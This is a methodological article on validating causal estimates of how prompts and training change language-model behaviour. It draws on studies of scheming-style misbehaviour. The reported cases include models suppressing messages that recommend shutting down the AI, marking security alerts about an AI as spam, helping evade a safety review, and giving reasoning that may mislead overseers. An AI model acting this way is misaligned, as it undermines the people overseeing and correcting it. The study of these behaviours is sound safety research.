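# Validating observational estimates of how training or prompting changes model behaviour

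## What does it mean for an estimate of a behaviour change to be wrong?

Developers change a language model's behaviour mainly in two ways. They can change its input, most often through the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), or they can change the model itself by training it on different data or with a different method. In both cases, someone will want to know how the change affected the model's behaviour. A company that has added a line to its coding assistant's system prompt may wonder whether the assistant now deletes files without permission more often. A safety researcher may suspect that a round of training made a model more likely to flatter its users.

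These are questions about cause and effect, and the cleanest way to answer them is an experiment. Often nobody ran one, so researchers estimate what the change did by fitting regressions to existing records. These might be logs of past use, in which some conversations had the new prompt and others did not, or a list of published models whose developers trained them in different ways. The estimate can be badly wrong, and more data of the same kind may not correct it, so it needs to be checked against more reliable evidence.

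An *intervention* is a change that someone makes to a model or its input. A *randomised experiment* assigns the intervention to cases at random. An *observational estimate* comes from data in which the intervention was assigned in some other way.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

In a single case, such as one model working on one task, Y(1) is the potential outcome with the intervention and Y(0) is the potential outcome without it. If the behaviour is yes-or-no, such as whether the model takes an unauthorised action, each potential outcome is 1 or 0. The effect of the intervention in that case is Y(1) − Y(0).

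The model handled the case only once, either with the new instruction or without it, so the log records only the outcome that followed. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of its examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard programme.

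Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. A new system prompt might raise the rate of a behaviour compared with the old prompt and lower it compared with no prompt at all. The intervention must also be specified precisely. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a patient who would survive a heart transplant by one surgeon but die after one by a less skilled surgeon, so "the effect of a transplant" on that patient has no single value. Similarly, "telling the model to act independently" could refer to many different sentences, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

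Statisticians deal with the missing outcome by estimating the average effect instead of the effect on a single case. The average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over some population of cases. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is the same as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Statisticians can estimate these two terms from different cases, so they don't need to see both outcomes for any one case.

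An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* gives the example of twenty relatives of Zeus, of whom ten would die if they all had a heart transplant and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Similarly, a prompt that made a model more reckless on some tasks and more careful on others could look harmless on average.

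Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model given the same task twice may misbehave once and behave the next time. The framework handles this by treating each potential outcome as a probability (in the textbook's example, Zeus has a 90% chance of dying with the transplant and 10% without). The average effect is then the difference between average probabilities.

### Why a coin toss works and a log does not

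If a coin flip decides which tasks get the new instruction, the tasks that get it are the same mixture as the tasks that don't, apart from chance. The average outcome among the tasks with the instruction therefore estimates E[Y(1)] for the whole population, the average among the rest estimates E[Y(0)], and the difference between them estimates the average effect. This works because the potential outcomes are statistically independent of which tasks received the instruction. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for this property, exchangeability.

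In a usage log, people have chosen which model to use, and their reasons may also affect the outcome. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of coding assistants, where the difficulty of a software repository may influence both which assistant a developer uses and whether the resulting patch works. Difficulty is then a *confounder*, something that influences both who or what receives the intervention and the outcome. An assistant that developers save for their hardest problems can have a poor record even if it is good.

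An invented example shows how large the damage can be. A company runs an AI agent on office tasks, half of them easy and half hard. Some of its teams add the line "act independently" to the system prompt. On easy tasks the line raises the rate of unsanctioned actions from 5% to 10%, and on hard tasks from 25% to 30%. The true effect is therefore 5 percentage points on either kind of task. But the teams mostly add the line when the work is hard. Of the 1,000 logged transcripts with the instruction, 900 come from hard tasks, and of the 1,000 without it only 100 do. If luck plays no part and every count falls exactly where the rates put it, the log looks like this:

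| Invented data: unsanctioned actions | Without "act independently" | With "act independently" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 points |
| Hard tasks | 25 of 100 (25%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 5 points |
| All tasks | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 21 points |

In the bottom row, the rate of unsanctioned actions is four times as high with the instruction as without it, a gap of 21 points, but the instruction caused only 5 of those points. An analyst who looks only at that row will attribute the whole gap to the instruction. Holland calls the raw gap the *prima facie* causal effect and shows that, when the effect is the same for every case, the gap equals the true effect plus the difference between what the two groups would have done without the intervention. Without the instruction, the transcripts that had it would have shown 225 unsanctioned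 actions on hard tasks and 5 on easy ones, a rate of 23%, compared with 7% for the transcripts that lacked it. That difference accounts for the other 16 points, and it exists because hard tasks lead to more unsanctioned actions under any prompt.

The remedy is to compare tasks of the same difficulty, as in the upper rows of the table, where the gap is 5 points for both easy and hard tasks. Averaging the two gaps, each weighted by its share of all the tasks (half and half here), gives 5 points. Statisticians call this adjusting for the confounder. A regression that includes a term for difficulty does much the same, provided that its mathematical form fits the data.

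The form of an estimate matters because an effect can be constant on one scale and vary on another. Many studies of model behaviour report an *odds ratio*, the odds of the behaviour with the intervention divided by the odds without it. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measures how changes to a model's surroundings alter its rate of unsanctioned behaviour, loosely describes an odds ratio of 2 as a doubled rate, which is fair when the behaviour is rare. In the invented data, the odds ratio is 2.1 on easy tasks and 1.3 on hard ones (the raw comparison gives an odds ratio of 5.2). The gap is 5 points on both, so a claim that the effect is "the same everywhere" has to specify the scale.

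Adjustment worked here because two conditions held that may not hold in real data. Somebody had recorded how hard each task was, and both hard and easy tasks appeared with and without the instruction, though unevenly. If the teams had used the instruction on every hard task and no easy one, there would have been nothing to compare. The need for a record is more worrying, because an analyst who had never thought of difficulty would find nothing odd about 28% and 7%. As König and colleagues stress, observational data alone cannot settle whether there are further confounders. That takes an experiment, or outside knowledge of how the data came about.

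### Bias, sampling error and coverage

The raw comparison and the comparison within difficulty levels are two *estimators*, or procedures for turning data into an estimate. If the same company produced many fresh logs of 2,000 transcripts and we applied one estimator to each, the estimates would vary by chance. This variation is sampling error, and it shrinks as the logs get longer. *Bias* is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true effect, and longer logs do not reduce it. The raw comparison has a bias of 16 points, and the comparison within difficulty levels has none.

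Researchers normally report an interval around an estimate to express sampling error, but that interval does not account for bias. Here the biased estimator has the narrower interval, so anyone choosing between the two estimators by interval width would pick the wrong one. The usual 95% interval for the raw gap runs from about 18 to 24 points. With ten times as many transcripts it would narrow to about 20 to 22, still centred on the wrong value. The interval for the adjusted estimate runs from just below zero to a little over 10, because that estimate depends heavily on the 100 easy tasks with the instruction and the 100 hard tasks without it. Ten times the data would narrow it to roughly 3 to 7.

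*Coverage*, the share of repeated studies in which the stated interval contains the true effect, measures this failure. For a 95% interval, it should be about 95%. In the invented example, the adjusted estimator comes close to that, but the raw comparison has practically zero coverage because luck would have to shift its estimate by well over ten points in the right direction. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating effects, reports both bias and coverage, with bias as a percentage of the true effect. By that measure, the raw comparison in the invented example has a bias of 320%.

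Both scores require the *ground truth*, the true effect, which analysts usually don't know in ordinary work. One way to know it is to write a simulator with the effect built in. Morris, White and Crowther (2017) recommend simulation particularly for seeing how methods perform when their assumptions are wrong.

Machine-learning researchers' first check is to hold back part of the data, fit a model to the rest and see how well it predicts the part held back. A model fitted to half of the company's log will correctly predict unsanctioned actions in 28% of the remaining transcripts with the instruction and 7% of those without. Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2023), in *Quantitative probing*, explain that this accuracy is no evidence about the effect of the instruction, because the held-back data come from the same distribution as the rest, whereas an intervention changes the distribution. Once the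 company puts "act independently" into every system prompt, the instruction will no longer indicate that the task is hard, and the rate across all tasks will be 20%, not 28%.

### Prompts can be re-run, large training runs mostly cannot

Holland's other illustration is a light switch. The room is bright when the switch is on and dark when it is off, so people conclude that the switch controls the light without running a randomised trial. He explained that this confidence assumes that the response does not depend on when one tries the switch, and that the first try does not alter the thing being tested in a way that affects the second.

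A language model answering a prompt can nearly meet both conditions. If its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed, each prompt determines a probability distribution over the texts the model may produce. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) states this formally. An analyst can also restart the model from the same point as many times as the budget allows. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes a simple test of whether politeness changes the length of a model's answers. The researchers classed prompts as polite or not, rewrote each into its opposite and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo. They could then observe both potential outcomes for every prompt, subject to the randomness of a single answer, though the comparison assumes that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered.

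The company in the invented example could do the same by running all 2,000 tasks both with and without the instruction. It would find rates near 20% with the instruction and 15% without it, a difference of about 5 points. It wouldn't need to know which tasks were hard, because each task would be compared with itself.

For many questions about prompts, an analyst can measure the true effect with a few thousand model calls by replaying the model on stored inputs. This requires a copy of everything the model saw, including files and tool outputs. Jin and Syrgkanis, who use replay, limit their method to single exchanges because in a longer conversation the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. They also still need a small randomised experiment to learn what users think of the new answers, since a replay doesn't produce users' opinions.

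For training, the definition of an effect is the same and the practical position is much worse. König and colleagues write ψ for the training recipe, which includes the architecture, the data, the random seeds and everything else that the developer controls, and a for a change to it. The effect of the change on an outcome y is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where ∅ means leaving the recipe alone. The unit is now an entire training run. To measure τ directly, a developer would train many models with the change and many without it and compare the averages. Nothing in logic forbids this. But a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips to train, and developers at that scale often get to train a model only once.

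More transcripts cannot make up for missing training runs. With a million transcripts from each of two models, we can measure very precisely how those two models differ, but we still can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training choice, from chance variation between the two runs, or from whatever else the developers changed. Small projects have this problem too. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, had one training run for each version of its training curriculum. The second version changed several features at once, including the share of scenarios that involved a repair, which fell from 55% to 40%. The comparison with the untuned models also involved a change in numerical precision. The paper warns that attributing the results to any single change would require several independent runs.

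Because researchers cannot afford this experiment, they experiment on smaller models, compare models that others have published, or look for variation inside a single training run, sometimes with quasi-experimental designs from the social sciences. Comparing published models brings confounding back, and König and colleagues single out calendar time as a confounder. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. This could reflect better architecture, but a range of evidence suggests that developers of newer models have also tuned their training data more closely to the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. A model's date is thus tied to both its architecture and its data, much as difficulty was tied to both the instruction and the unsanctioned actions in the company's log. The analyst of that log could split the table by difficulty, but an analyst comparing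 published models would need to know what went into each model's training data, which developers commonly keep private even when they publish the weights.

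## How are the effects of prompts estimated and checked?

An analyst who suspects that a prompt changed a model's behaviour can rewrite the prompt, run the model again and count how often the behaviour occurs. Researchers usually want to know about several features of a prompt in many situations, so they vary the features together and use a regression to separate the effects. When there are hundreds of thousands of transcripts, they use another language model, called a *judge*, to label whether each one shows the behaviour. Both the regression and the judge can distort the estimated effects, even when prompts are assigned to runs at random.

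### Twelve factors varied at random

For *Propensity Inference*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, built 11 environments. Each is a simulated task that gives the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour. In one, the model sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert about an AI as spam.

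The researchers then chose 12 factors to vary. They call six of them strategic because they would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. These include whether the system prompt states a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, whether the AI faces replacement and whether anyone will review its actions. The six non-strategic factors include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult humans, and the calendar date of the scenario. Every factor varies in every environment, with a few exceptions (for instance, two environments have no goal conflict). For each run, the researchers set the value of each factor separately at random. The study covers 628,653 runs across 23 models from four developers. The judge, GPT-5, labelled 132,669 runs (21%) as unsanctioned.

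The regression has this form:

P(unsanctioned action by model M in environment E) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(M,E) − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, and each c assigns a number to every value of its factor. b(M,E) is an intercept fitted separately for each pair of model and environment, so some pairs can misbehave more than others under any prompt. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds equals b + c₁ + … + c₁₂, so changing one factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. When the researchers pooled several models and environments, they used the same c's for all of them.

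The four factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, the instructions about misaligned behaviour and the instructions about independence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, puts the effects of the first two at roughly a factor of 1.5. In regressions that each covered one model in one environment, when either of these two factors had a clear effect, it raised unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. It made little difference whether the action would achieve anything or what the tag around the model's reasoning was called. For most models, strategic factors accounted for between 30% and 70% of what the regression explained.

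### What randomisation secures

Because the factors were drawn independently, a stated goal appears in about 89% of the runs with a goal conflict and about 89% of the runs without one. Every other pair of factors is also unrelated except by chance. In the company's log from the previous section, by contrast, hard tasks tended to come with the instruction to act independently. Because of the random draws, the coefficients estimate causal effects within these environments. The same regression would be biased if fitted to the company's log without a term for difficulty.

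Randomising prompts can still give a biased estimate if some runs drop out and the prompt or the model's behaviour affects which ones. About 6% of the runs in *Propensity Inference* crashed. The researchers read the error messages and traced over 95% of the crashes to problems with outside infrastructure, such as failing to fetch a key for the model. These crashes came in short bursts when every new run failed, so they are unlikely to be linked to the model's behaviour.

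Estimating the effect of a goal conflict also doesn't explain why the effect occurs. The largest effects came from the Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which the judge's instructions counted as unsanctioned. The researchers think the reason may be benign, since a tense situation is a good reason to check. When they left out this environment and three others where the label was debatable, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The original estimates correctly measured how the conflict changed the labels, but those labels covered more than misbehaviour.

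### Interactions and empty cells

In the equation, a goal conflict multiplies the odds by the same number whether or not the model is also instructed to act independently. If the true multiplier differs between these two cases, the factors *interact*. The equation has no term for interactions, so the fitted coefficient is a compromise between the two cases that depends on how often each combination occurred.

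Suppose that "act independently" multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 4 when there is a goal conflict and has no effect otherwise, from a starting rate of 10% in both cases. If 75% of runs have a conflict, as in *Propensity Inference*, a regression without an interaction term gives an odds ratio of about 3.1 for the instruction. If only 25% do, it gives about 1.6. Each number correctly summarises its mix of runs, but neither is the instruction's effect with or without a conflict. *Propensity Inference* searched briefly for interactions with one factor, whether the action would succeed, and found none that were significant. It did not search further, partly because interaction terms have wide uncertainty and are probably smaller than the main effects.

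Interactions can even reverse the direction of an effect. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, study tendencies such as risk aversion, where too much and too little can both lead to a wrong choice. Given a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, a model with too little risk aversion picks the 1% chance and a model with too much takes the $10. A prompt that encourages caution would improve the first model's answer but could worsen the answer of a model that was already choosing well, so a single coefficient for the prompt might be near zero. Their equation multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the tendency is within a certain range. They prompted models towards both extremes and found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on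 tasks outside it.

Empty cells are a more visible problem in *Propensity Inference*. In 74 of the 253 pairs of model and environment, the judge found no unsanctioned behaviour. All 678 of GPT-5's cases came from just one of the eleven environments, where a model compiles a review and can fail to flag an incorrect automated decision. An empty cell shows that the behaviour is rare, but it gives almost no information about the ratio between the rates with and without a prompt. If a prompt raised the true rate tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the researchers ran the model 350 times with the prompt and 350 times without it, they would see no cases in either set of runs about two times in three.

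The prior fills the gap. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a stated range of plausible values for each coefficient and narrows that range as data come in. The prior for each c is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes multipliers between about 1/7 and 7 plausible and centres them on no effect. The researchers call this prior uninformative, which is true when there are plenty of cases, but when there are none the estimate is largely the prior itself. They recognised this problem for six models and left those results out of the comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors.

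A common way to handle sparse data is *partial pooling*, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend in *HiBayES* for evaluations of AI systems. The analyst assumes that the environments' effects vary around a common average, rather than being identical or unrelated, and estimates both the average and the spread. Each environment's estimate is then pulled toward the average, more strongly when that environment has little data. Suppose the average odds ratio is 1.5 and one environment's estimate is 4, with a standard error as large as the spread between environments. Partial pooling moves that estimate halfway to the average on the logarithmic scale, to about 2.5. If the standard error were a fifth as large, the estimate would hardly move. The drawback is that an environment whose effect really is unusual will look more ordinary than it is.

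*Propensity Inference* uses the HiBayES software but does not pool the effects in this way. The researchers considered giving each model its own sensitivities that varied across environments, but judged that they would need many more environments. Instead, they reweighted the data so that each model counted equally and variations on one scenario counted for less, which they admit is somewhat unprincipled. This affects how to read the intervals, because the 628,653 runs come from 11 environments built on six underlying scenarios, and more runs in the same scenarios cannot show how much an effect would change in a new one.

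Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test of the regression on simulated data with known effects. The closest check they report is a test of fit. For a few selected pairs of model and environment, the researchers reran a random subset of the configurations until they had 30 runs of each, which let them estimate how well any equation based on the settings could predict the outcome. A regression with extra terms for features specific to each environment captured about half of what was predictable, on average, and the standard 12-factor version often captured much less. Because of the randomisation, the direction of the average effects is probably right despite the poor fit. There is less reason to trust the intervals. In some of the regressions, the four sampling chains (repeated searches for the plausible range of each coefficient) produced different answers, and the researchers discarded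 the chains that fitted worse. A test on simulated data with the same empty cells and weights would have shown how often the intervals contain the true effect.

### Environments tuned until the behaviour appears

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared, in a few cases trying about a dozen modifications. This risks what they call *circular analysis*, where the procedure for finding the behaviour creates the effect that the study reports.

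A hypothetical example shows how large this problem can be. Suppose that threatening a model with replacement makes no difference on average, but that models react erratically to exact wording. One scenario in ten, with or without a threat, produces misbehaviour in 40% of runs, and the rest produce none. A researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then deletes the threat to measure its effect. The shortened scenario is a new text with the usual one-in-ten chance of having the 40% rate, so its expected rate is 4%. The researcher reports that removing the threat cut misbehaviour from 40% to 4%, and concludes that the model is trying to preserve itself. Randomly assigning the threat in the final experiment would not remove the bias, because the researcher had already selected a scenario in which the threat version produced misbehaviour.

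The remedy in *Propensity Inference* was to judge each modification on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. If half of the trial runs contain a threat and half don't, a scenario is as likely to be kept because of its version without the threat as because of its version with it, so the false effects cancel on average. However, the trial runs weren't balanced in this way, because the researchers deliberately made the settings they expected to cause trouble more common, with a goal conflict in 75% of runs and some kind of threat in 75%. They acknowledge that this could bias the estimates towards less misbehaviour in the rarer settings, and they consider the bias minor but didn't measure it. It would be hard to measure, because the obvious comparison is with untuned scenarios, which produced almost no misbehaviour to count.

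### Pooled odds ratios

The researchers prefer odds ratios to differences in rates because a rise from 1% to 5% seems a bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four points. This is reasonable, but odds ratios have an awkward property that differences in rates lack. In each of two invented environments of equal size, a prompt assigned by coin toss multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by exactly 4.

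| Invented data | Rate without prompt | Rate with prompt | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 10% | 30.8% | 20.8 points | 4 |
| Environment B | 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 points | 4 |
| Both pooled | 50% | 64.0% | 14.0 points | 1.78 |

The pooled odds ratio is 1.78, although there is no confounding and the odds ratio is 4 everywhere. The pooled difference of 14.0 points is the average of 20.8 and 7.3. Odds don't average like that because they are a curved function of the rate, so mixing cases with different baselines pulls the pooled odds ratio towards 1. Statisticians call the odds ratio *non-collapsible*.

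The separate intercepts in *Propensity Inference* prevent this when the different baselines belong to different models or environments, but not when baselines vary within an environment for reasons the equation leaves out. In one environment the model reviews transcripts of other AI runs, and the random choice of transcripts seems to have had large effects on at least one model's behaviour. The 12-factor regression has no term for that choice, so its odds ratios there will be closer to 1 than the odds ratio for any particular set of transcripts. Two studies of the same prompt can therefore produce different odds ratios just because one used more varied tasks. Anyone comparing them should also ask for the rates with and without the prompt.

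The rates also help prevent readers from mistaking an odds ratio for a ratio of rates when the behaviour is common. An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rise from 5% to 7.3%, but only from 50% to 60%.

### Errors by the judge

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy on yes-or-no labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it labels as cases, and *specificity* is the share of innocent transcripts that it labels as innocent. If the true rate of the behaviour is p, the rate that the judge reports is

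(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p.

If the judge is equally accurate with and without the prompt, the first term is the same in both rates and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The reported difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, this factor is 0.85, so a true rise from 10% to 20% is measured as a rise from 13.5% to 22%. The estimate is 1.5 points too small, and labelling more transcripts won't change that. But the analyst can correct it by checking a sample of labels by hand to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then dividing the reported difference by the factor.

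Judge errors distort odds ratios much more when the behaviour is rare. If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the rate measured with the same judge rises only from 5.9% to 6.7%, because false alarms outnumber real cases. The measured odds ratio is then less than 1.2, although the true one is about 2.

Judge errors that depend on the prompt are more dangerous, because they can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that an instruction to plan strategically doesn't change the model's actions but makes its reasoning sound more scheming, and that the judge's specificity drops from 95% to 90% as a result. If the true rate is 1% with and without the instruction, the reported rate rises from 5.9% to 10.8%, an odds ratio of about 1.9. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the instruction did cause the extra positive labels. Researchers can check for it by having people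 label a random sample of transcripts from each condition and comparing the judge's accuracy on the two samples.

In *Propensity Inference*, the judge received a specific description of the behaviour in each environment, such as suppressing a particular message. The researchers revised the judge's instructions until mistakes were rare. This should limit errors, but the paper doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, either overall or by factor. In many of its environments the behaviour occurs at a rate of around 5% or less, so a few false alarms in a hundred would matter.

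### Testing one explanation at a time

A regression over 12 factors can only find the effects of the factors researchers chose to include. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with unexpected behaviour and looks for its causes. Its system, CHIVE, runs a target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and proposes causes. It tests them by editing the prompt, sampling 30 new responses and comparing how often the behaviour occurs with and without the edit. A typical investigation includes 5 to 15 such edits and costs one or two dollars.

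In one case, a short function called randomNum had parameters named max and min. Google's Gemma-3-27B stated in 26 of 30 responses that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had led Gemma to misread the arithmetic. In another case, the investigation traced a model's willingness to help an employee evade a safety review to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

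Thirty responses are enough to detect only large effects. When the rate is near 50%, an edit that does nothing will appear to move it by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, counted it as having no such effect if the rate moved by at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. This makes false positives very unlikely, but some real effects are still counted as negatives. An edit that truly cuts the rate from 50% to 20% will show a change of 15 points or less about one time in ten.

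Selection can also bias these estimates, because the 30 responses that led the system to flag a behaviour also supply its baseline rate. If the behaviour happened to be common in that batch, the baseline is too high and any edit will seem to reduce it. This bias should matter little with a 50-point threshold, and the researchers also repeated each edit and kept only the results that held up, roughly nine in ten. They removed edits that changed several things at once, as well as behaviours with no clear cause, such as a character in a story changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording. Such cases suggest that some of the effect of any edit may come from rewording alone. After all the filters, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma remained.

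Karvonen and colleagues used the results of the experiments as known answers for testing other methods of explaining behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read a transcript and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use tools that read the target model's activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations in plain language, another describes them in words, and a third breaks them down into labelled features. None of the three improved the predictions, including when the team used predictors from OpenAI and Google and after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never the link between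 them. For the edits that changed the behaviour, the word-based descriptions stated a causal connection in only 0.6% of cases.

The researchers discuss the result's limits at length. Anyone who can sample from a model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect, so the test is a proxy for situations where no clean edit exists. The behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Developers use these tools on subtler questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something, and such states may leave clearer traces. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues still advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive. A statement that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed permissions without that view, and nobody ran the experiment to test this.

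Asking a model how edits would change its own behaviour does not remove the need for experiments either. The researchers trained two models to make these predictions, and both improved greatly, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same data about the target predicted the effects just as well. The improvement came from the experimental results in the training data, and the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

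### Does the stated reason drive the action?

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a hypothesis about what caused the action, but that hypothesis can be wrong. In one transcript from *Propensity Inference*, Claude Opus 4 dismisses a direct message that calls for cancelling the AI's rollout because, it claims, direct messages reach the chief executive anyway, which contradicts the system prompt. The researchers saw this kind of justification fairly often and could not tell whether the model was confused, whether something else caused its behaviour, or whether the text was meant to mislead an overseer.

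Comparing runs in which the model gave this reason with runs in which it didn't would not show whether the reason led the model to dismiss the message. The experiment was randomised, but it did not randomise whether the model gave the reason, so this comparison is observational. Whatever led the model to give the reason may also have led it to dismiss the message.

Researchers can test a suspected cause in the prompt by removing it. Much of the work on whether stated reasoning is faithful does this with planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model's answer changes when the hint is removed, the hint affected the answer, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on models that reason before answering and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning. In some of these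 cases, the reasoning was unfaithful to the cause.

If the suspected cause is a step in the model's reasoning, the researcher has to change that step. The researcher keeps the reasoning before the sentence in question, replaces that sentence with a different one, and lets the model continue from there many times. The researcher then does the same with the original sentence and compares the results. If Claude Opus 4 dismissed the message equally often with and without its claim about direct messages, the claim would not be the cause of the dismissal. However, the model may write the same reason again a few lines later, which would hide a real effect. A replacement that the model would never have written may also change its behaviour simply by being strange. The method also requires the full text of the reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it. For many of the models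 in *Propensity Inference*, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning or none.

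## How are the effects of training estimated without retraining?

Because developers can rarely afford to repeat a training run, researchers use past runs to compare models from different developers, facts that appeared more or less often in one training set, texts that a model saw at different times, or successive versions of a product. These comparisons estimate different effects, and each needs its own assumption to support a causal interpretation.

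### Regression across published models

A scaling law predicts a language model's performance from its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) asked how much accounting for other design choices improves this prediction. They collected 92 openly released base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The models date from 2019 to 2024 and have between 11 million and 110 billion parameters.

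For each benchmark T, the researchers fitted a function f that predicts the score of model M:

predicted score of M on T = f(A_M, D_M)

A_M stands for the model's architectural features, such as its number of layers, and D_M for features of its training data, such as its size and the percentages of web pages, code and books. The function is a collection of decision trees, which split models by questions such as "more than 20% code?" and add up the resulting predictions. Unlike a straight line, trees can fit a feature that helps up to a point and then harms. Many developers don't publish their data mix, so the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and used a classifier to sort them by type. When checked against known training data, the share of web-like text in these samples had a correlation of 0.92 with the real share.

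The additional features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3–28%. Models with more code in their training data did better at programming but worse on several tests of language and common sense, and a code share of 15–25% seemed the best compromise. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is the benchmark closest to the behaviours that concern safety researchers, but scores on it varied little between models, so guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of only 3.7 percentage points. The full set of features reduced this error to 2.3 points.

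The code result is causal only if models with the same values on the other features differ in the share of code in their training data for reasons unrelated to their scores. Liu and colleagues call their analysis observational and leave causal claims to experiments.

Regression estimates can mislead because developers make many choices at once and reuse them. A developer often trains several sizes of model on the same data, with the same architecture and similar optimisation settings. If a developer that uses a lot of code also filters its data unusually well, and the database has no column for filtering, the estimated effect of code will include the benefit of filtering. Adding that developer's other models won't separate the two effects, because they share both choices.

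This also means that 92 models contain less information than 92 independent cases would. If they came from 23 developers that each used one data mix to train four model sizes, the regression would have only 23 separate observations of the share of code. Correlation between features reduces the information further. In a linear regression where two features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be with unrelated features. The 92 models then give about as precise an estimate of either effect as 17 models with unrelated features would. If two features always change together, the regression cannot separate their effects, however many models it includes.

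The way Liu and colleagues chose features adds to the difficulty. They added features one at a time, always taking the one that reduced the prediction error most. If two features carry the same information, this procedure keeps only one, which then gets credit for both. They then interpreted the predictors with Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. A feature that merely identifies a good developer can have a large Shapley value. So can one that indicates a recent model, because of the confounding by calendar time that König and colleagues describe.

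As a controlled check on the regression, the researchers trained models with 460 million parameters on Dolma, a public collection of text, and varied the share of code or web pages. Each model saw 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a tenth of the number they had planned the learning-rate schedule for. Because small models barely differ in accuracy, the researchers mainly compared loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right answers. The results largely agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% balanced language and programming. The web result was less clear, because loss on TruthfulQA was slightly lower with 50% web data than with 30%, although accuracy changed as predicted.

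These runs are much stronger evidence for the code finding than the regression is, because they changed only the data mix. They are less informative about the size of the effect in fully trained models with billions of parameters.

Liu and colleagues also considered that developers may be more likely to publish models that turned out well. For each architectural choice, they checked whether the noisier estimates tended to be larger, as they would if people had emphasised lucky results. After they corrected for this, the architectural choices had small effects, at most about 3 percentage points. The correction can't account for models that nobody released.

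### Adjusting for measured confounders

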